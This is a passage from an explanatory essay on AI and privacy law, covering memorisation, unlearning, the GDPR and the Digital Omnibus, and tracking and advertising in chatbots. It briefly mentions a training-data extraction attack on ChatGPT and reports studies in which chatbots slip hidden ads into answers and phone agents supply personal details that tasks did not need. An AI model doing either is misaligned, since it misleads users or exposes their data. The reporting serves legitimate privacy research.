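3.6 × 8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

A token of ordinary text takes several bits to store even after good compression, so a model of this size can hold only a tiny fraction of its training data. Most posts probably leave nothing in the model that anyone could extract. The people most at risk are those whose details appear repeatedly, such as someone whose phone number is in the signature of every message she posts to a public forum. Removing duplicates before training protects them without excluding anyone.

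Like extraction, inference puts privacy at risk. The tests on Reddit users showed that a model can infer facts about a person from text she writes later, even if it never trained on her writing.

### Why deleting a record doesn't change the model

If a company deletes a post from its database, the models it has already trained stay the same. Training works through the data in small steps, and each step changes the parameters, *w*, a little:

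new w = old w − step size × gradient(record, old w)

The gradient shows which way to move each parameter to predict this record better. It depends on both the record and the current parameters, which all the earlier records have shaped. The company can't remove the thousandth record just by subtracting the thousandth change, because every later step would have been slightly different without that record.

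The sure way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which for a large model can cost many millions of dollars. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their predictions. Removing a record then requires retraining only one model, on a twentieth of the data. But each model learns from less data, so accuracy can fall, and nobody builds the largest language models this way.

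Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops producing certain information. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models that were meant to forget some material while keeping their general abilities still retained 21% of it on average. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, which showed that the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

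A company can also filter a model's outputs, for example by blocking a person's name. This protects the person from other users of the service but not from anyone who obtains the model itself, so it offers almost no protection when anyone can download the model.

### When does a model count as personal data?

If a trained model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and neither principle limits what a company does with it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, only statistical relations between fragments of words.

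The European Data Protection Board disagreed that December in its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set, and very unlikely that ordinary questions to the model would reveal such data by accident. A regulator has to consider all the means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by documenting how they filtered the training data and how well the model resisted known attacks.

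The results on memorisation support the Board's case-by-case approach over Hamburg's general rule. A model that can reproduce most of a novel holds more than relations between word fragments, while a small model trained on deduplicated text may well pass the Board's test. But the test depends on the attacks known at the time, and ChatGPT might have looked safe before anyone tried asking it to repeat a word forever.

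A developer also needs a legal ground for training, and most rely on legitimate interest. The Board sets out a test in three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as developing a chatbot to assist users.
2. The training must be necessary for it, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. The amount of personal data counts here.
3. The interest must not be outweighed by people's rights. Regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, and protections such as an unconditional opt-out or a waiting period before training begins.

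If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model contains personal data, regulators must judge case by case whether the breach also makes the company's later use of the model unlawful. A company that deploys somebody else's model should have made appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. But if the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't affect its later operation.

This leaves an awkward incentive, because a company could gather posts unlawfully, train on them, show that the finished model is anonymous and go on selling it. Regulators can still fine the company for the training and, where proportionate, order it to delete the model, but they have to act against the collection itself. The Board also did not address the compatibility of purposes or the special protection for sensitive data, the two hardest issues for old social media posts.

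### Old posts and the Cologne ruling

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU. The consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025. Meta began training four days later.

Suppose a woman wrote a public Facebook post in 2012 about recovering from a knee operation and mentioned her sister's depression. The Cologne court accepted, on the first step of the Board's test, that developing AI was a legitimate interest for Meta.

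On necessity, the court reasoned that training requires large amounts of data, that nobody can reliably anonymise all of it, and that no less intrusive method would be as effective. This is the weakest part of the ruling. In June 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1* presented models trained only on openly licensed and public domain text, which performed about as well as Meta's models of similar size from 2023. Meta can reply that its 2023 models had fallen well behind newer ones by then, and that it wanted to train on European languages and humour, which old books don't supply. As with ad targeting, whether using the data is necessary depends on how much quality a court expects the company to give up.

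Three facts counted in Meta's favour in the balance of interests: the posts were already public, Meta removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The woman could do either in 2025, if she noticed the announcement. But when she wrote the post in 2012 she couldn't have expected this use, and a user who had died or forgotten the account could do nothing.

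The sister's depression is a harder problem, because health data have special protection. The woman lifted that protection for her own knee operation by making it public, but her sister did not make the depression public. By analogy with earlier rulings on search engines, the court held that the prohibition on using such data applies only once the sister asks Meta to remove them. She may never learn that the post exists. The holding is also hard to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Meta, which made the company's intentions irrelevant.

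The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, but it wasn't linking a person's data across the two services.

So the same posts get less protection from training than from behavioural advertising, for which Meta needs consent. The reason for the difference is that an ad system profiles the woman to influence her, while training uses her words to learn how people write. Purpose limitation is meant to distinguish between uses in this way. But the ruling was a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings and binds no other court. The court also said little about what Meta may later do with the model.

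### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a legislative package that would add Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

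The Council, which represents the member states, at first rejected Article 88c. Its April 2026 draft did so although the EU's two data protection bodies had supported the idea in February if the law added safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. Technology companies objected. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complains that the draft mentioned AI training only in a recital, an explanatory passage before the law's articles, and warns that national authorities might interpret it differently.

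By September the clause was back, and on 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position that contains it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main provisions:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right in Article 21 |
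| Sensitive data in training sets | Allowed as a residue | Allowed only if incidental. Companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Definition of personal data | Excludes data whose holder can't reasonably identify the person | Unchanged, but a new article treats pseudonymised data similarly when a third party holds them |

The change to the right to object matters most. Under Article 21, a person who objects to processing based on legitimate interest must give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The article gives everyone an unconditional right to object only to direct marketing. Under the Council's text, a woman could therefore, without giving a reason, stop Meta from using her posts to send her marketing, but she might have to give one to stop it from training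 a chatbot on them. Meta could still choose to accept every objection.

Max Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), a statement from his campaign group, noyb. The group argues that training would automatically be lawful and that companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers. It also points out that the Council's added safeguards only repeat existing duties.

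The group is right about the safeguards, but "automatically" goes too far. Legitimate interest includes a balancing test, and Cornelißen reads the Council's text as keeping it. A legal ground also doesn't suspend Article 5, so minimisation would still apply. The main danger is that courts will take the clause to mean that AI companies should normally win the balancing test. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European teachers' unions express fear of such a presumption. They also object that a leaked September draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its specific protections on minimisation and transparency.

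The clause could also undermine the *Schrems* ruling against keeping data for ads indefinitely. If training is a lawful purpose of its own, a platform can argue that it needs to keep posts from 2012 for the next model.

Supporters reply that little would change, because companies already rely on this ground to train models. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform". It considers the exception for sensitive data more fundamental, since anyone who gathers text on a large scale will pick up some health or religious data, and a strict reading of the current law would make such training permanently unlawful. The Irish minister Helen McEntee says the Council's position simplifies the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy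 concerns* (2026). However, in a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, according to Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. Germany's vote doesn't show that it opposes the AI clause, since noyb counts it among the clause's supporters. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament agrees on a text.

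### Can developers train on less personal data?

A company can minimise data without shrinking the training set. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed when each available technique protects people and found that few do so at all three stages: when a company collects the data, while it stores them, and after it has trained the model.

| Technique | What it reduces | What remains |
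|---|---|---|
| Fewer features, such as dropping names and locations | What the company knows about each person | Clues in the remaining data |
| Fewer records | The number of people exposed | Full exposure of everyone still included |
| Coarser data, such as age ranges | The chance of singling somebody out | Facts shared by everyone in a group |
| Federated learning | Raw data held by the company | Information in the updates and the finished model |
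| Differential privacy, added during training | What the model reveals about any one record | The raw data, which the company still collects |

Removing features works well for a table, where the developer can delete the column for religion, but free text has no columns to delete. The Reddit tests showed that a language model can often infer a writer's location even after a tool has removed the place names.

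Coarser data can also reveal a fact about someone without revealing which record is his. Suppose a hospital publishes patients' ages and postcodes only in ranges, so that every patient looks the same as at least nine others. An outsider who knows a man's age and postcode has at most a one in ten chance of picking out his record. But if all the patients who match have HIV, the outsider still learns his diagnosis.

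In federated learning, each user's phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the company only the changes to the parameters. The company combines the changes from many phones. It never receives users' data directly, but Staab and colleagues cite attacks that recover complete training examples from a single phone's changes. Developers therefore often encrypt the changes so that the company sees only their sum, or add random noise to them.

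Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer limits how much any one record can change the model, then adds noise, so that for every possible result:

chance of result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained a model on a certain post. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 88% (e² / (1 + e²)). If ε is 0.1, the limit is 52%.

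In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. Google's tests detected no memorised passages, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. For somebody with ten stretches in the training data, the guaranteed ε is 20, which is almost no privacy guarantee.

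Differential privacy can also conflict with minimisation. The noise hides individual records, so a developer needs data about more people to reach the same accuracy, as Staab and colleagues point out. Dropping irrelevant features, by contrast, makes differentially private training work better.

A regulator therefore has to decide which danger matters most. If it fears theft from the company's servers, it should prefer federated learning or fewer records. Differential privacy during training does not prevent theft of the raw data, but it is the better protection when anyone can download the model.

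### Limiting what a trained model is for

All these techniques deal with the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue in *Updating purpose limitation for AI* that the law should also restrict the trained model. A hospital might train a model on patients' records, with their consent, to help doctors detect depression. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't prevent the hospital from selling it to an insurer that scores applicants or an employer that screens them. The applicants never gave the hospital any data, and the patients consented only to medical research.

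Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require anyone who trains a model to state its purpose and use it only for that purpose. This addresses a problem Viljoen also describes, in which data from some people lead to decisions about others. For the depression model, the rule would be clear and valuable. For a chatbot, it would either ban most of what people use chatbots for or allow a purpose like "answering questions", which excludes nothing.

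The French data protection authority, the CNIL, says in its AI guidance that a developer that doesn't yet know how customers will use a general model must at least state what type of system it is and what it can foreseeably do. This description is more informative than "improving our services", but it restricts the developer very little.

For general models, rules on particular uses seem more practical. A legislature can forbid insurers from inferring depression from an applicant's writing, whichever model they use and whatever data it was trained on. Like other rules on use, such a rule is hard to enforce, since an insurer could run a downloaded model on its own computers without anyone noticing.

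### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies destroy their models. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. According to the FTC, the company had misled users about whether they could turn the feature off, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

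In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2024 the security company Avast agreed to delete the products and algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from users' browsing records. The FTC had accused Avast of selling these records, which came from people who had installed its software to stop tracking.

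In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), law professor Tiffany Li calls the lasting effect of data on a model an "algorithmic shadow". Deleting only the data leaves this effect in place, so a company that breaks the law may keep most of what it gained. Deleting the model removes the gain, and nobody has to prove that the model memorised a particular record. The prospect of losing a model also makes collecting data riskier for companies, whatever they plan to do with it.

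The models in these cases were fairly narrow, and unlawfully obtained data were central to them. If a thousandth of a general language model's training data came from a breach, destroying the model would also destroy the work that went into the other 99.9%, along with every service that depends on the model. A court would probably consider that disproportionate. Deleting the original model also achieves little once a company has published it for download or used its answers to train a successor.

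A regulator can act more easily before training starts, when an objection can still keep a post out of the model. An objection made a year later can only affect the next model. In February 2024, the FTC warned companies that quietly rewriting their privacy policies to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. That August, the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August.

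## What changes when chatbots carry advertising?

Chats are valuable for advertising as well as for training. Someone choosing a mattress may tell a chatbot her budget, her back trouble and the date she is moving house, and a click on a mattress page would reveal none of this. The chatbot has to receive her message to answer it, so limiting what the company collects would do little to protect her privacy. The company can still choose how long it keeps the message, whom it shares it with and what else it does with it.

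### ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a question about hiking trails may lead to an ad for boots. Meta AI itself shows no ads. The table draws on OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, and on *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* by Zoltan (2026), who checked the companies' pages on 6 December.

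| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Below answers, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan | On Facebook and Instagram |
| What can influence them | The current chat, rough location and language. With personalisation on, also past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads | Typed and spoken chats, along with Meta's other data |
| Excluded topics | Personal health, mental health and politics, among others | Topics that Meta lists as sensitive |
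| Countries | 89, but no personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | Not the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Ways to refuse | Turn off personalisation, pay for a dearer plan, or accept fewer free messages | No opt-out, though users can keep WhatsApp separate from their other Meta accounts |

Zoltan reports that ChatGPT's personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it, while Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a notice with a promise to ask users first. They may be describing different countries.

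Turning off personalisation limits how OpenAI uses data, but not how much it holds. Old chats stay in the user's history, where a thief could still steal them or a court could still order OpenAI to hand them over. Deleting the advertising data, which takes OpenAI up to 30 days, does not delete the chats.

Meta's design raises concerns about both collection and use. It adds a new kind of data to a record that may already contain thousands of actions, and it helps sell things elsewhere by using questions that people meant for the assistant. Meta runs the assistant in the EU without using questions this way, so the assistant evidently doesn't depend on it.

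According to Zoltan, Microsoft's Copilot shows ads that can draw on chat history and other Microsoft data, and Google puts ads in its search engine's AI answers. Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity had no ads in early December.

### What advertisers pay for a conversation

Advertisers give ChatGPT "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then picks the ad. In the usual version of such an auction, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, much as in Meta's auction, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

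price per click = runner-up's score / winner's predicted chance of a click

Suppose a mattress shop bids $4 and has a 2% chance of a click, while a furniture chain bids $5 and has a 1% chance. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.05, so the mattress shop wins and pays 0.05 / 0.02 = $2.50 per click. If past chats show that the user has back trouble, the shop's chance might rise to 4%. It would then pay $1.25 per click, and OpenAI would still earn an average of five cents per showing. In this kind of auction, the platform earns more from additional data about a user only if the data also raises a competing ad's chance of a click or leads advertisers to bid more.

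Ads chosen only from the current chat can still lead to more data collection. Advertisers can ask OpenAI to aim for purchases instead of clicks, and they can put OpenAI's measurement code on their own websites to report what visitors do there. This offsite data is much like the data Meta receives from the shoe shop. Zoltan describes a test of American telehealth sites in which the code sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

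### When the context is an illness or a visa

Contextual advertising is usually the milder kind, but one message to a chatbot can reveal more than months of browsing. Under the EU Court of Justice's rulings, a message from which someone can deduce an illness is sensitive data, so a company would probably need explicit consent to choose an ad based on it, even if the company deleted the message immediately.

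OpenAI tries to keep ads away from sensitive conversations, which requires software to recognise them. To use invented figures, if people had 100 million chats about their health in a week and the software caught 99% of them, a million could still carry ads. OpenAI's help page also doesn't include legal problems among its examples of sensitive topics, although the list isn't exhaustive.

Advertisers can't see the chats, but a click can reveal what one was about. Suppose an immigration lawyer creates a set of ads with the hint "people whose visa is about to expire" and, as OpenAI allows, adds a label to their link. When someone clicks, the lawyer's website receives the label, and so may any tracker on the site. The lawyer and the tracker's operator can then guess what the person was asking about, though they may be wrong because OpenAI treats hints only as guidance. Search ads carry a similar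 risk. In both cases, the harm comes from disclosing a single fact, so keeping a shorter history of the user wouldn't prevent it.

Protecting children also requires analysing chats. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, and it estimates age partly from the topics users discuss and when they use ChatGPT.

### Which chatbots send conversations to trackers?

Websites that run chatbots often contain the same tracking code as online shops. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They created accounts, accepted all cookies, submitted two prompts to each site and moved between the conversations while recording everything the browser sent. They asked general chatbots about the weather and finding a dentist, and asked specialised ones a routine question and a sensitive one, such as about anxiety medication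 or immigration status.

| Sent to at least one tracker | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| Exact words of a prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Title or prompt, and the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Title or prompt and email address, both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 sites sent titles and nine sent prompts. The researchers found a direct technical link between the conversation and the email address for only some of the sites in the last row. One of these was AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, which sent the two together in a single request to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

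Most of this seems to be accidental. A chatbot usually gives each conversation a title that summarises the user's question, and uses it as the page name. Analytics code automatically reads page names, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website, so on a chatbot it collects the summary, which may reveal what the user is worried about. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's web address, which trackers also read. On two other sites, a Microsoft tool that records visitors' behaviour copied the prompt from the text box.

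Google received more than 40% of the tracker traffic from the general chatbots. Bekos and colleagues can't tell what Google or any other recipient did with the conversations. They tested only American connections with cookies accepted, and sites change their trackers often. *Tracking Conversations*, an earlier study of 20 chatbots, used the single prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company.

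### Does refusing cookies help?

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, tested nine of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and eight of their Android apps. Most of the researchers work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that the researchers ran the tests in Spain in May 2026, asked the chatbots about a medical condition, and compared what happened when they ignored, refused or accepted cookies. They analysed each combination of settings once, after trial runs gave consistent results.

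All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking service, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

Refusing cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active, Rijo reports. That figure makes refusal look less useful than it is, because the services include tools for customer support and fault reports as well as advertising. Trackers went on collecting data at four of the nine chatbots, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*. The team's project page, LeakyLM, gives details from May for four services:

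| Service | Sent even after refusal | Sent only after consent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free accounts) | Link and title, to Google Analytics | Nothing further observed |
| Claude | Link and email address, to the support tool Intercom | Account and page details, to Meta and ten other analytics and marketing services |
| Grok | Link and title, to Google Analytics | Link and title, to Meta and TikTok |
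| Perplexity | Link and email address, to the monitoring service Datadog | Nothing further observed |

A link to a chatbot conversation matters most when anyone who has the link can open it. Claude and ChatGPT keep conversations private unless the user shares them, but Grok conversations were open by default. When users shared a Grok conversation, TikTok also received a screenshot and some of the text. Zahn notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that trackers read the conversations.

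Claude has no ads but still sent data to advertising companies, presumably to measure its own marketing. Paying for an account doesn't guarantee protection either, since the researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. A user who chooses a chatbot without ads may avoid one use of her chats, but several companies could still hold parts of them.

### How companies and regulators responded

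Before the study was finished, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had found. The researchers notified the other services, of which four passed the findings to the relevant staff, two acknowledged the message, and one, the legal chatbot TheLawGPT, fixed the problem. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. Cornelißen writes that xAI, Grok's developer, hadn't replied to the Madrid researchers five months after they contacted it, and that Grok's links were still public on 10 September.

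The Madrid team reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the UK in April. The Spanish authority then asked for the subject to go before the European Data Protection Board in June. European regulators were examining the findings by late September, according to *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026). EU rules generally require consent before a website uses advertising trackers, so sending data to those trackers after a user refuses is the easiest practice to challenge.

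On 1 October the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), warned of privacy risks from personalised advertising in chatbots. At the time, ChatGPT's ads in Germany used only the current chat, so ChatGPT was not yet personalising ads there in the way the authority warned about.

### Ads inside the answers

OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and advertisers can't alter them. Outsiders can't verify this, and experiments suggest users might not notice if it stopped being true. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 179 people chatbots that either answered normally or worked personalised product ads into their replies. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred the answers with hidden ads.

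*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found in a shopping experiment that ads in a chatbot's answers can also change what people choose, even with a label and a warning. A company can do this by instructing the chatbot, without any record of the customer. Limits on data would therefore do little to prevent this harm, but a rule against paid promotion in answers would address it directly if regulators could inspect the instructions.

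### Assistants that remember and buy

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts so that users don't have to repeat them. It might store a woman's knee injury, the most she would pay for a hotel room and her plan to leave her husband in March. Each fact helps with something she asked for, but the same facts could also help choose an ad for painkillers, set the price of her room or find clients for a divorce lawyer.

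Data minimisation offers limited protection to someone booking a hotel through a chatbot, because the chatbot needs facts about her to help her. Purpose limitation fits the problem better, since it could let the chatbot use her budget to find a room without revealing that budget to the hotel. But the company running the chatbot would have to keep track of why it stored each fact, and "personalising the assistant" is as vague a purpose as "improving users' experience".

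Companies can also find new uses for memories their chatbots have already saved. In November 2024, when OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised scepticism, pointing out that Facebook and Instagram had also started without ads. ChatGPT's first ads arrived 15 months later. OpenAI's help page makes no exception for memories saved before the ads began, so something a user mentioned in 2024 could influence an ad today if she has personalisation on.

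Longer conversations may contain a disproportionate share of private facts. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of conversations that users had shared, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer ones came in the last quarter of the conversation, about 4.5 times the rate in the first three quarters. People who share their chats may be unusually careless, but the result is a reason to delete long conversations sooner.

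Agents, which carry out tasks such as filling in forms and placing orders, can also spread data to other companies. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 tasks in ten phone apps. The agents' most persistent failure was filling in optional personal details the task didn't need. A person ordering shoes might leave her date of birth blank, but an agent that has it in memory may supply it. Developers could fix much of this by having agents leave optional fields empty unless the user says otherwise.

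Spain's data protection authority advises people to set clear limits for AI agents, avoid giving them permanent permissions and check their memory and history, according to Europa Press's *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The advice is sensible, but it relies on users to keep checking a record they bought the agent to manage.
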